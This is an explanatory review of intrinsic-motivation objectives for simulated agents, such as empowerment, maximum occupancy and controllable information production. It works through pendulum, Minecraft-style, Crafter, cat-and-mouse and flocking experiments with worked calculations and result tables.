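An upright pole has high empowerment because small pushes have large effects there. For example, a tap might set a light one-metre rod, with a weight at the end and free to turn without friction, moving at one degree per second. If the rod hangs down, gravity pulls it back and it never swings further than about a third of a degree. If it stands upright, gravity pulls it further over, and after one second it is about 3.7 degrees from where it began. An agent that can tap left, tap right or do nothing, and reads the angle to the nearest degree one second later, will get three different readings at the top, so its empowerment there is 1.58 bits. At the bottom it will get the same reading whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero.

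The sensor's limited precision is essential to this argument. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that the effects of random jolts to the pole grow at the same rate as the effects of the agent's pushes. Sensor error does not grow, so at the top the effect of a push soon stands out against it. Without any noise, empowerment would be useless as a measure for a continuous machine, because every action sequence would lead to a slightly different state and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere.

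Klyubin and colleagues tested this on a cart and pole. At each step the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. It considered all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes and observed only the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins. For a pole at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole stood upright. Past a critical lean, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero, because the force was too weak to stop the fall and every sequence ended with the pole lying on the cart. The greedy agent kept the pole balanced. Unlike the agent in *Causal Entropic Forces*, it did not have to lift the pole from below, because a fallen pole could not be raised again in this simulation.

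A pole leaning to one side while swinging quickly back towards the vertical had 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright pole. But the agent could not bring the pole into such a state by its own pushes, so it balanced the pole upright instead. The outcome therefore depended on which states the agent could reach and hold, as well as on the empowerment of each state.

### Pendulum, bicycle and gymnast

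Jung and colleagues extended the method to machines whose states vary continuously. For each action sequence, their program drew 200 random samples of the possible resulting states, then ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the samples. They tested the method on three simulated machines that engineers use as benchmarks.

One example was the pole on a weak motor from the first section. The motor could produce at most about half the torque needed to hold the pole out sideways, and the empowerment agent looked only three steps of 0.2 seconds ahead. It found almost the same motion as the comparison agent by comparing nearby states. The comparison agent, which had the penalty, could choose well only after information about the target had spread back through the whole range of states.

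The bicycle moved forward at 10 kilometres per hour, and its rider could shift their weight, turn the handlebar or do nothing. A lean of more than 12 degrees counted as a fall, after which no action had any effect. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at many combinations of lean and tipping speed. It stayed up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and many of the falls were physically unavoidable. One fall was due to sampling error. The bicycle had recovered from the mirror-image tip to the other side, and it recovered from this one too when the program used more samples.

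The *acrobot* is a model of a gymnast hanging from a bar, with two rigid links and a motor only at the hips. It swung up and held a handstand, which is a hard control problem. But its two original actions, full torque in either direction, were too crude for balancing, so Jung and colleagues added a third, a controller tuned for the handstand with engineers' methods. Far from the handstand, this action did the same as one of the other two, so it gave the agent an extra option only near the handstand. That extra option may itself have raised the position's score. The acrobot is therefore weaker evidence than the pendulum that the machine's own motion made the goal attractive.

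In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moved. It reached steady performance after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received an explicit penalty for every step away from the upright position, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states. Once trained, RMAX did somewhat better as measured by that penalty. The agent's faster learning wasn't due to empowerment alone. It also received a bonus for actions whose results it couldn't yet predict, and it used a model that generalises smoothly between similar states, while RMAX had to visit its grid cells one by one.

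The main obstacle to looking further ahead is the amount of computation required. Five actions over three steps make 125 sequences, but over ten steps they make nearly ten million, and the work grows with the square of that number. Jung and colleagues extended the horizon for the bicycle and the acrobot by holding each action for several simulation steps. They also had to choose the horizon, step size and amount of added noise for each machine by trial and error. With too little noise, every state looks equally good, and with too much, the agent cannot tell its actions apart.

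### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent can also gain control by changing the world around it. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani placed an agent in a world of blocks modelled on *Minecraft*. The agent had 12 actions, including moving, picking up a block and putting one down. Over 15 steps, these allow about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the program tried 1,000 at random and counted the different positions where the agent ended up.

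Sampling misses places that are hard to reach. If only one sequence in a thousand leads to a position, 1,000 samples will miss it more than a third of the time. The estimate therefore favours positions that the agent can reach by many routes. An agent with exact values can get stuck at a position that is slightly better than those next to it, even when a much better one is a few steps away. Random errors in the estimate sometimes helped the agent leave such positions.

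Salge and colleagues first compared agents with three different bodies in a small world with earth below and air above. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built staircases. An agent that could fly cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that could do neither mostly stayed where it was, because it could never have climbed out of a hole. Its estimated empowerment still included the positions it could reach by digging down, even though it could have used those options only once. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in the world it had made than in the other's.

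Lava divided the next world in two. If the agent touched the lava, it died, and its movement commands no longer did anything. It usually picked up a block, carried it to the lava, placed it on top and walked across. The agent only chose its next action each time, though an observer might have thought it was following a plan to reach the other side. Holding a block already scored higher than not holding one, because the agent then crossed the lava in some of the sampled futures.

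In the last world, lava spread towards the agent from the far corner. In about 50 runs from the same starting position, no agent died. Most built a small island and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Their strategies differed only because random sampling led them to move different blocks before the lava became a threat.

The agents were cautious because, under the simulation's rules, a dead agent could not move and so had zero empowerment. The program needed no separate penalty for death. The agents also had a perfect model of how their world would respond, including how the lava would flow. Because the program counted only the agent's own position, empowerment amounted to mobility. Salge and colleagues expect that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it would have reasons to build other things.

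Klyubin and colleagues had earlier made use of this dependence on sensors by designing the sensor through simulated evolution. Their agent lived on an endless grid with a signal source, and each candidate sensor was scored by the four-step empowerment it gave. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters of detectors that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells out, the best sensors were thin arcs that showed only the direction. The agent's possible moves were the same throughout, so only the sensor changed how much control the agent could detect.

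### From a list of sequences to a matrix

Tiomkin and colleagues avoid listing sequences by assuming that the agent can make only small pushes. They start with the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. They then multiply the rates of change from one moment to the next to calculate how far each push along that path would shift later states. The results form a sensitivity matrix.

A standard operation splits this matrix into independent directions in which the agent can influence the future. Each direction acts as a separate noisy line with its own gain ρ, which says how strongly a push comes through. If all noise is Gaussian, the capacity of the whole is

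C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the power the agent allocates to direction i, and these amounts must add up to its limited total. A procedure called *water-filling* finds the best split. If two directions have gains of 4 and 1 and the agent has one unit of power, seven-eighths of it goes to the more sensitive direction. If the agent has less than three-quarters of a unit, all of it goes to that direction.

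The method is much faster than listing every possible sequence of actions. Tiomkin and colleagues divided half a second into 500 steps and let the agent vary its torque at each one. Even with only two choices per step, a full list would have had more than 10^150 entries. Their simulated pendulum rocked itself upright in about 13 seconds and then stayed up with very small torques. The method also raised and balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The same method applies to versions of empowerment that count other stretches of actions and later states, including the "kicked" variant of the causal entropic force, which raised the single pendulum in about 10 seconds.

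The method applies only to small actions and small noise. It suits a pendulum, where every push shifts the future a little, but not the block world, where putting down a single block can make a new region reachable at once.

Belikov describes another way to avoid the list, in which a learning agent estimates its control from experience. A second model uses the states before and after each step to predict which action the agent took. The reward for a step is log q − log π, where q is the probability this model gave to the action taken and π is the probability the agent's policy gave it. On the panel of lamps from the first section, an agent that presses at random therefore gets a reward of one bit per press if the wires work and zero if they are cut.

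On average, this reward cannexceed the true one-step empowerment, and the two are equal only if the guesses are as good as possible and the agent uses its actions in the best proportions. The agent therefore has to vary its behaviour to be rewarded for its control, whereas the original measure fully includes options that the agent never uses.

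## Why does an agent that seeks only varied behaviour look for food and avoid predators?

An empowerment agent can sit in the middle of a room and never use the options that attracted it. The maximum occupancy principle counts only the variety that an agent produces as it acts, so unused options add nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present it as both a theory of animal behaviour and a way to control machines. Kiefer describes rewards such as food, under this principle, as a means to go on living and exploring. This reverses the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved because it helps animals find rewards.

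### How the agent values a state

The value of a state is the variety that the agent can expect to produce from there on:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

The sum runs over all future steps t, and γ is the discount factor. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. In a world without chance, the action determines the next state, so the second term is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0 in most of their experiments, so the agent sought only varied actions.

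The researchers chose entropy because they could prove that it is the only measure that meets a few simple conditions. A rare step should bring a larger reward than a common one, and the reward should change smoothly with the step's probability. The expected reward for a two-step path should equal the sum of the expected rewards for its steps. A step with probability ½ followed by one with probability ¼ makes a path with probability ⅛, so the measure has to turn products of probabilities into sums of rewards. The logarithm does this, and the average of −ln p is entropy.

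To find the best policy, the program gives each action a score:

Q(a) = β H(S′ | s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state).

The probability of an action and the value of the state are then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q/α) and V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q/α),

where both sums run over the actions available in that state. The agent favours actions with high scores but never completely rules out the others. If α is 1, an action whose score is higher by ln 2 is twice as likely. The program starts with a value of zero for every state and applies the formula for V repeatedly until the values settle. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always leads to the same, correct answer.

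An absorbing state, such as death, allows only one action with one possible result. It therefore has no entropy of either kind, now or later, and its value is zero. No state can have a lower value, because these entropies are never negative. Death therefore has the lowest possible value even though the designer sets no penalty for it.

### Two doors

For example, suppose α = 1, β = 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent faces two doors. One leads to a room where it will have two actions at every step forever, and the other leads to an absorbing state.

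In the room, choosing between the two actions with equal probability adds ln 2, or one bit, at every step. With discounting, the room is worth ln 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 ln 2. The scores of the two doors are therefore 9 ln 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 512 and 1. The agent picks the first door with probability 512/513, or 99.8%, even though the calculation has no term for survival.

The best policy includes the remaining 1 in 513 chance because a little randomness in a choice adds a little entropy, and this gain outweighs a small enough risk of death. The risk adds up if the agent faces it often. If the room had a third action that led to the absorbing state, the agent would take it about once in a thousand steps, and would more likely than not be dead after a thousand steps.

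The preference for survival also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.5, the room is worth only 2 ln 2, and the agent would walk through the fatal door one time in three.

### Hunger

Food affects an agent's choices if the agent has a store of energy and dies when the store runs out. Suppose an agent can carry three units of energy and can walk left, walk right or eat at each step. Walking uses one unit, and eating fills the store. With the same weights and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent eats with a probability of 39.6% when its store is full, 53.5% with two units left and 99.95% with one unit left. With one unit left, it is in nearly the same position as the agent at the doors, because every action except eating leads to the absorbing state.

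Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the same idea in a grid of four connected rooms. Each room had 25 cells and a food source in one corner. The agent could stay where it was or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, except into a wall. It could store up to 100 units of energy, lost one at every step, and gained ten for each step it spent at a food source. The discount factor was 0.99.

They compared the occupancy agent with an agent that moved at random and one that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for reaching food. This survival agent would normally have taken the same best action every time it was in a given state. To make it more variable, they had it act at random on 45% of its steps, a rate at which it lived about as long as the occupancy agent.

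In runs of up to 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms. It visited every cell unless each meal gave it very little energy. The survival agent spent most of its time around one food source, and the random agent starved before it had visited much of the grid. When the occupancy agent was short of energy, it headed for food with almost no variation in its movements.

The food is in the corners, where the agent has only four actions. These allow at most two bits of variety, compared with 3.17 bits for the nine actions in the middle of a room. The corners offer the least immediate variety on the grid, but the agent goes there because the energy from food lets it act in more varied ways later.

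### A mouse that distracts a cat

The next experiment added a second way to die. The agent was a "mouse" in a small arena with one food source, an obstacle in the middle and a home area that a "cat" could not enter. The mouse died if the cat caught it or if its energy ran out. Visiting the food filled its energy store, which held 15 units. The cat moved partly at random, but was about 55 times as likely to step straight towards the mouse as straight away from it.

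The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle. The cat followed, leaving the food unguarded. A mouse with plenty of energy ran from the cat, but one close to starving risked capture to reach the food.

A survival agent learned the same behaviour but made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise, while the occupancy agent went clockwise about half the time. Going clockwise may be only slightly safer in this arena, but an agent that maximises survival will choose the safer route whenever it isn't acting at random. An occupancy agent gains from using both directions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues again matched the two agents' average lifetimes, so the occupancy agent's greater variety did not come from taking more fatal risks.

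The program did not need to represent deception to produce this trick, even though it looks like a plan to deceive the cat. It used the exact probabilities of the cat's moves to compute a policy in advance for all 12,870 combinations of the two animals' positions and the mouse's energy.

### A pole that won't stand still

On the cart and pole, empowerment, the causal entropic force and the survival reward described in the first section all favoured an upright pole. The occupancy agent instead kept the pole swinging from side to side through a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. It also used much more of the track.

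The swinging follows from the formula for the policy. When the pole is near the vertical and the cart is far from the ends of the track, every push is safe for the moment, so the agent chooses almost at random and the pole soon leans. As the pole approaches the 36-degree limit, some pushes would lead to failure, so the agent favours those that would prevent it. Once the pole is out of danger, the agent goes back to choosing almost at random.

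Adding random actions to an agent that seeks only survival does not make its behaviour as varied as the occupancy agent's. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the survival agent act at random often enough that the two agents' average lifetimes matched, and its pole still moved through a much narrower range. The survival agent acted at random equally often in safe and dangerous states, whereas the occupancy agent varied its actions most where this did little harm.

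### A pet behind a fence

So far the agent has sought variety only in its own actions. In another experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave weight to the variety of the next state, which included a second creature. The agent shared a grid of 25 cells with this "pet", which moved at random. A fence down the middle column could confine the pet to one side, but the agent could walk through it. The agent could open or close the fence using a lever in one corner. Neither creature needed food or could die.

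With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the lever was just another action for the agent to vary. As β rose to 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, and the pet roamed the whole grid.

A pet with open space around it has nine equally likely next positions, or 3.17 bits of state entropy. A closed fence on one side leaves only six, or 2.58 bits, so the pet loses 0.58 bits on every step it spends beside the fence. In the lever's corner, the agent has five actions instead of four, which adds at most 0.32 bits of action entropy, and only while the agent is there.

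Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of "altruism" (their quotation marks) because the agent gives up some freedom of action to give its pet more. But the agent's calculation does not include the pet's welfare. A balloon drifting at random would have the same effect on the agent. The agent would also keep the fence open even if the pet would be safer behind it, as long as the pet's death did not reduce the variety of future states.

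### A quadruped with no task reward

In the experiments so far, a program could calculate the value of every state or, for the pole, of a fine grid of states. A simulated four-legged robot has too many joints for this, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that normally rewards an agent both for doing its task and for varying its actions. They set the task reward to zero. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high.

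After three million training steps, the robot could stay upright and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun. A robot that received a reward of 1 per step survived just as long once Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had adjusted how often it acted at random. But this second robot stayed closer to its starting point and spent long periods in nearly the same place.

They then gave the robot a store of energy and placed food some distance away. The robot walked to the food first and made varied excursions afterwards. It reached the food sooner than the survival robot, although by more varied routes. They trained five robots of each kind and left one survival robot out of the analysis because it often failed to find the food.

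### Comparison with two other objectives

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an empowerment agent in the four rooms. It looked five steps ahead and went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart test, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, as in earlier tests.

The other comparison came from active inference, a theory of behaviour in which an agent updates its beliefs about the world from what it observes and has built-in preferences about which states to be in. The agent chooses actions that minimise *expected free energy*, which is low when it expects to reach preferred states and make informative observations.

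In the four rooms, an agent that minimised expected free energy and had a very slight preference for the food cells settled at the food. When balancing a pole, it also kept the pole near vertical, even though it had the same preference for every state except failure. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that such an agent can always minimise expected free energy by taking a fixed action in each state, so it has no need to vary its actions unless several are equally good.

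The comparison favours the maximum occupancy principle because that principle maximises varied behaviour. The empowerment agent followed the greedy rule and chose at random only to break ties, which partly explains its predictable behaviour. The results show that the objectives differ, but not that either explains animal behaviour better or is a better way to control a robot.

### Food that the agent cannot see

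The agents in the four rooms always knew where they could eat. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to a world where food can run out or return without the agent seeing it. The grid had 25 cells and two food sources in opposite corners, eight steps apart. At each step, each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it.

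The agent had to act on its belief about each source, which was the probability it gave to that source being full. After the agent left a source, this probability drifted towards 50%. The equations stay almost the same, but a state now includes the agent's beliefs as well as its position and energy.

The agent could store up to 30 units. With more than 15, it spread its choices over many actions and moved around the grid. At 15 or below, its choices narrowed and it headed for food. An active inference agent that always took its best action settled at one food source. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead, so it could not take the distant one into account.

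To find out whether the difference was just a matter of randomness, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how randomly the active inference agent chose its actions. At one setting, its policy entropy and lifespan were both similar to those of the occupancy agent. The behaviour of the two agents still differed:

| | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
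| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

Random actions do not take an agent far if it keeps returning to the same place. The active inference agent had two reasons to return to the food sources. They provided energy and were the only places where it could learn about the hidden food. The occupancy agent had no preference for information for its own sake, so it could leave whenever it had enough energy.

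Like the occupancy agent, the active inference agent behaved in a more directed way as its energy fell. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices less random, it lived much longer but hardly left its chosen food source. It survived an average of 4,883 steps at the least random setting, compared with 539 at the most random.

The result also depends on the active inference agent's penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the dead state a preference of one in a million, which implies a total penalty of about 1,382 when discounted over an endless future. They used a penalty of 100 instead, because the agent then survived and still explored. At the higher penalty, it lived far longer but used a much smaller part of the grid. The lower penalty therefore probably reduced the gap in exploration between the two agents, but it also reduced the active inference agent's advantage in survival.

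### Is food only a means to further movement?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues claim that food and other rewards are only a means to occupy more of the space of possible actions and states. This is true of their simulated agents because the objective has no term for food, so a meal is valuable only for the states it makes possible.

They also tested the claim by changing how much energy the agent in the four rooms could store. With a small store it ate often, and with a large one it ignored the food most of the time. The agent with three actions behaves the same way. It eats on about 53% of its steps if it can store three units, but with an unlimited store it would eat on a third of them, the same as if it chose at random.

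Survival is also a means to varied behaviour, as an extreme case of the same example shows. If the store holds only one unit, any walk is fatal, so the agent can stay alive only by eating at every step. That life has almost no variety and therefore almost no value to the agent, so at each step there is about a one in five chance that it walks and dies.

Someone who saw only how often an agent eats could mistake an agent with a specified food goal for one without. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated an agent that earned a reward for eating and a bonus for varied actions. As they increased the weight of the bonus, the agent ate less, and the curve closely resembled the one for an occupancy agent with a growing store. They take this similarity as evidence that a designer can do without a food reward.

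A survival agent can also treat food as a means, since it needs energy to stay alive. It differs most clearly from the occupancy agent when both have enough energy. The survival agent then tends to stay near the food, while the occupancy agent leaves. This supports the narrower claim that these occupancy agents eat to keep moving, not just to stay alive.

The evidence about animals is much weaker. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after long training, and that adult male birds vary a learned song more when they sing alone than when they court a female. Both observations fit a principle under which behaviour stays variable after learning, but neither shows that an animal eats so that it can keep moving. Noise in the nervous system or a habit of checking whether the world has changed could also explain them.

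All of these experiments were simulations, and most of the worlds were tiny. The four rooms had 104 cells, and the mouse's world had 33. Except in the quadruped experiment, the program had an exact model of how the world worked, including the cat's habits and the chances that hidden food would return. The quadruped had to learn from experience, but in its food test Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues included the food's position among its inputs.

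## Does such behaviour appear in larger worlds and in groups?

In *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game similar to *Minecraft*, a player gathers wood, makes tools, fights zombies and can starve. One version for AI research gives the agent 17 actions and describes each moment with 1,345 numbers. Ten steps allow about two trillion action sequences. To maximise empowerment exactly, a program would have to work through all of them in every state the agent could reach, which was possible in a room of 25 cells but is infeasible in *Crafter*.

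### Skills in place of action sequences

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, avoid the problem by counting skills. A skill is a whole policy, so unlike a fixed sequence of actions, it can react to what happens along the way. One neural network holds all the skills, and a list of numbers selects which one to use. The program picks a skill at random, and the agent carries it out. A second network, the guesser, then predicts the skill from the starting state and a later state. The agent earns a reward when its skill is easy to recognise from the result. Belikov describes the same idea for single actions.

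For example, suppose an agent has eight skills. If each one ends in a different place, the guesser can always identify it, and the ending gives three bits of information about which skill was chosen. If the skills share their endings in pairs, a perfect guesser gives the right skill a probability of ½, compared with ⅛ by chance, and scores two bits. A poor guesser that can only narrow the choice to four skills scores one bit, although the true figure is still two. The average score is therefore a lower bound on empowerment, as with Belikov's reward. It may also be too low because the agent has not found its best skills.

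An agent that learns skills does not necessarily seek empowerment, because it could learn many skills for its starting place and never look for a better one. Ji and colleagues therefore train another policy, whose reward in each state is the average estimated value of eight random skills begun there. In each episode, this seeking policy moves the agent for the first 100 steps, and then a random skill takes over from wherever the agent is. The agent thus practises its skills in the places the seeking policy finds, and the results show how good those places are.

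### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues tried the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a walled arena with a ball. In one version, the guesser received all 42 features of the state, including the ant's joints and the positions of the ant and the ball. The seeking policy walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, and the skills then set off in many directions. In the other version, the guesser received only the ball's position. The ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. Because the ball started at the centre in this version, the walk alone is weak evidence that the ant was seeking the ball rather than the middle, and the kicking and dribbling are better evidence.

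A third test used a robot gripper and three cubes in the corner of a bounded play area. Only the positions of the cubes counted as outcomes. The gripper moved in behind the cubes and waited. Its skills then knocked the cubes in different directions.

Ji and colleagues compared their results with two earlier methods, VIM and LatentGCE, which use neural networks to estimate how much control fixed action sequences give. In the first ant test, both agents barely moved. In the second, neither reliably approached the ball, and when LatentGCE reached it, the ant sometimes kicked it into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. In the cube test, both agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay close to them. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code themselves, because neither method has a complete public version. Their LatentGCE found the upright position of a simple pendulum and the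 centre of a box, so faulty code probably doesn't explain its failures in the larger worlds. Their VIM failed even on the simple machines, as it had in an earlier comparison.

They also removed or replaced parts of their method. When they trained the seeking policy and the skills separately, each from the starting position, the ant no longer reached the centre and the gripper no longer reached the cubes reliably. When they gave the guesser more freedom in how it compared the earlier and later states, the estimated empowerment in the first ant test went up, but the behaviour got worse. In the ball test, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard method, and the skills hardly moved it.

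A flexible guesser can learn to recognise a skill from a tiny movement, so an agent can earn a high score for control over something trivial. In the robot tests, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states that the guesser sees so that tiny differences don't count. Sensor error has the same effect in the pendulum calculations of Tiomkin and colleagues. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has gained useful control, and Ji and colleagues judge their agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball.

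### Tools and shelters in *Crafter*

In *Crafter*, the guesser saw only the agent's inventory, which has 12 features, so collecting materials and making tools counted directly as control. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because control over these would include making them worse, and they did not want a skill for losing health. The seeking policy and the skills still received the full observation.

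The agent received no reward for the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or defeating a zombie. After a billion steps of training, it typically unlocked seven or eight per episode. The best earlier result for an agent exploring without a task reward was about 5.5. In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within the first 100 steps. From that same point, different skills led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, mine stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

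Early in training, agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, an arrangement Ji and colleagues call a house. The published pictures come from selected episodes, so they show that the agents can build these shelters but not how often they do. The agents learned to dodge and kill enemies. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived learned to stay alive but not to do the more complex crafting.

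The margin over earlier methods is less secure than it looks, because the step total is incomplete. For every counted step, the program ran another 0.9 uncounted steps in copies of the game to train the guesser.

The agents that unlocked the most achievements in *Crafter* did not have the soundest estimate of empowerment. The reward for a skill measures how well the result fits that skill, minus how well it fits skills in general. Without the subtraction, agents explore more, but the score is no longer a lower bound on empowerment. Ji and colleagues left the subtraction out at the start of training and then phased it in, reaching 40% of its full weight after a billion steps. Agents trained with the full subtraction throughout unlocked far fewer achievements, and agents that never had it unlocked more than nine. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof of steady improvement assumes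 a perfect guesser, which a neural network is not.

### Seeking positions where small disturbances grow

The inventory restriction is the kind of design choice that Shah and Tiomkin (2026) want to avoid in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*. They object that empowerment and related objectives make a designer choose which actions and observations to count. Their own objective uses only the agent's motion and measures how fast small disturbances grow along its path.

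If two copies of the one-metre rod from the earlier empowerment example start upright but very slightly apart, and both receive identical pushes, the gap between them soon multiplies by about 23 every second. If both rods hang down, the gap does not keep growing. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, so it is 3.1 per second for the upright rods and zero for the hanging ones. Mathematicians call such rates *Lyapunov exponents*. A machine with several joints has several of them, and controllable information production is the sum of the positive ones.

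"Controllable" refers to what happens when the agent reacts. Shah and Tiomkin prove that disturbances grow no faster under the best possible feedback than under fixed pushes. But the score is the growth under fixed pushes, and it has no term for the strength of the agent's motors, so for the same path, an upright pole scores equally well with a strong motor and with one barely able to hold it. Control matters because the agent must reach an unstable position and stay there to keep scoring highly.

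A planner chooses each action by testing many sequences of pushes in an exact simulation and scoring the path each would produce, minus a small penalty for effort. It refines the best sequences, carries out the first push and plans again.

Shah and Tiomkin tested this on four machines that all started hanging down. The cart and pole is powered only at the cart, the double pendulum only at its base, and the triple pendulum at every joint. The "gibbon" is a flat humanoid model that hangs by its feet from fixed points. The score was the height of the pole's tip or the gibbon's head during the last tenth of the run, with 0 for hanging and 1 for fully upright. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, except for empowerment, whose runs involved no randomness.

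| Objective | Access to the machine's dynamics | Cart and pole | Double pendulum | Triple pendulum | Gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable information production | Exact | 0.9996 | 0.9913 | 0.9931 | 0.9319 |
| Empowerment | Exact | 0.9996 | 0.5433 | 0.3430 | 0.3988 |
| Variety of states (APT) | Exact | 0.5488 | 0.4503 | 0.4622 | 0.2394 |
| Skill learning (DIAYN) | Learned by trial | 0.0221 | 0.2339 | 0.4865 | 0.4649 |
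| Skill learning (DADS) | Learned by trial | 0.0684 | 0.0107 | 0.0608 | 0.1430 |
| Skill learning (SMM) | Learned by trial | 0.6171 | 0.0112 | 0.2513 | 0.4458 |
| Curiosity (ICM) | Learned by trial | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0069 | 0.5122 |

Only the new objective raised all four machines and held them up. A machine can get a middling score by swinging continuously through every height, not only by staying half raised. DIAYN, for instance, consistently found swinging motions.

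Shah and Tiomkin suggest why the other methods failed. Skill-learning methods reward an agent for behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Several easy poses meet that condition, so the agent can earn the reward without learning to hold the upright pose, which is the hardest. Curiosity methods reward an agent for results that its own model failed to predict. If the model learns quickly, the reward runs out, and if it learns slowly, the agent may end up moving wildly and unpredictably. Ji and colleagues get better results from skill learning because they use it as a measure and leave the seeking to a separate policy.

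The methods in the table differ in more than their objectives. The first three had the exact equations, while the last four had to learn from experience, using the default settings of published code. The skill-learning methods had one advantage, because Shah and Tiomkin scored only the skill with the greatest average height. The empowerment method had the equations but not the planner, and chose each push by its immediate effect on empowerment. Some of its shortfall may therefore come from not planning ahead. In the earlier study by Tiomkin and colleagues, it did raise a double pendulum, although the motor there was at the middle joint. The fairest comparison is with APT, which rewards a path for visiting widely spread states. It used the same planner and equations, and its highest score was 0.55.

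Shah and Tiomkin chose to score the agents by height. They say that they wanted useful physical behaviour and that objectives such as diversity and curiosity have other aims. An agent that learns ten different ways to hang down may do well by its own objective and still score close to zero. The choice of machines also matters, because all four have an unstable upright position, where disturbances grow fastest. In a further test without such a position, a ball in a box lost half its speed whenever it hit a wall. The agent kept the ball away from the walls, while random pushes spread it evenly over the box.

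### Eight agents and two doors

When several agents share a world, each one's options depend on what the others do. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett work out what path entropy implies for a group that has to choose. In their example, eight agents face two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which.

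If the left door is the richer one, then four of the five possible futures lie behind it. An observer who treats all futures as equally likely expects each agent to go left with probability 4/5. If the right door is richer, the probability is 1/5. Averaging over the two cases gives the chance that exactly A of the eight agents go left:

P(A) = ½ × C(8, A) × (4^A + 4^(8−A)) / 5⁸,

where C(8, A) is the number of ways to pick A agents out of eight. All eight agents use the same door 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. At least seven use the same door about half the time, compared with 7% for coins.

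The agents stick together because the same unknown fact affects all their futures. If the number of later options is more uncertain, the calculation implies that an agent choosing after A others have gone left and B have gone right will go left with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). For example, after three have gone left and one right, the next goes left with probability 2/3. If a door may also turn out to be a dead end, the next agent is more likely to follow the majority.

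Sticking together can protect the group. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of spotting a threat behind one of two doors. An agent on its own avoids the threat 55% of the time, counting lucky guesses. A group of ten that always moves together and follows any member that spots the threat avoids it 83% of the time.

Mann and Garnett did not simulate agents that seek entropy, and they see no clear reason for an individual animal or person to want more varied futures. They suggest instead that social rules evolved that tend to make futures more varied. Their result therefore supports a link between uncertain futures and group cohesion, but it does not show that keeping options open motivates anyone.

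### Flocks that keep their view changeable

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated agents that seek variety. Each agent is a disc on an endless plane. At every step, it can move straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It sees the other discs through a ring of 40 sensors, each of which is on when other discs fill more than half of that sensor's field of view.

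For each of its five possible moves, an agent looks four steps ahead and counts the distinct views it could have across as many as 156 future positions. It predicts these views by assuming that all the other agents will keep flying straight, then takes the move with the highest count. In a world without noise, this count is closely related to empowerment.

Fifty such agents formed a tight flock that flew in one direction. On a scale where 0 means random headings and 1 means perfect alignment, they scored about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. They also collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a control. The objective does not specify staying together or flying in the same direction. Avoiding collisions is closer to being built in, because the count excludes everything that would follow a collision.

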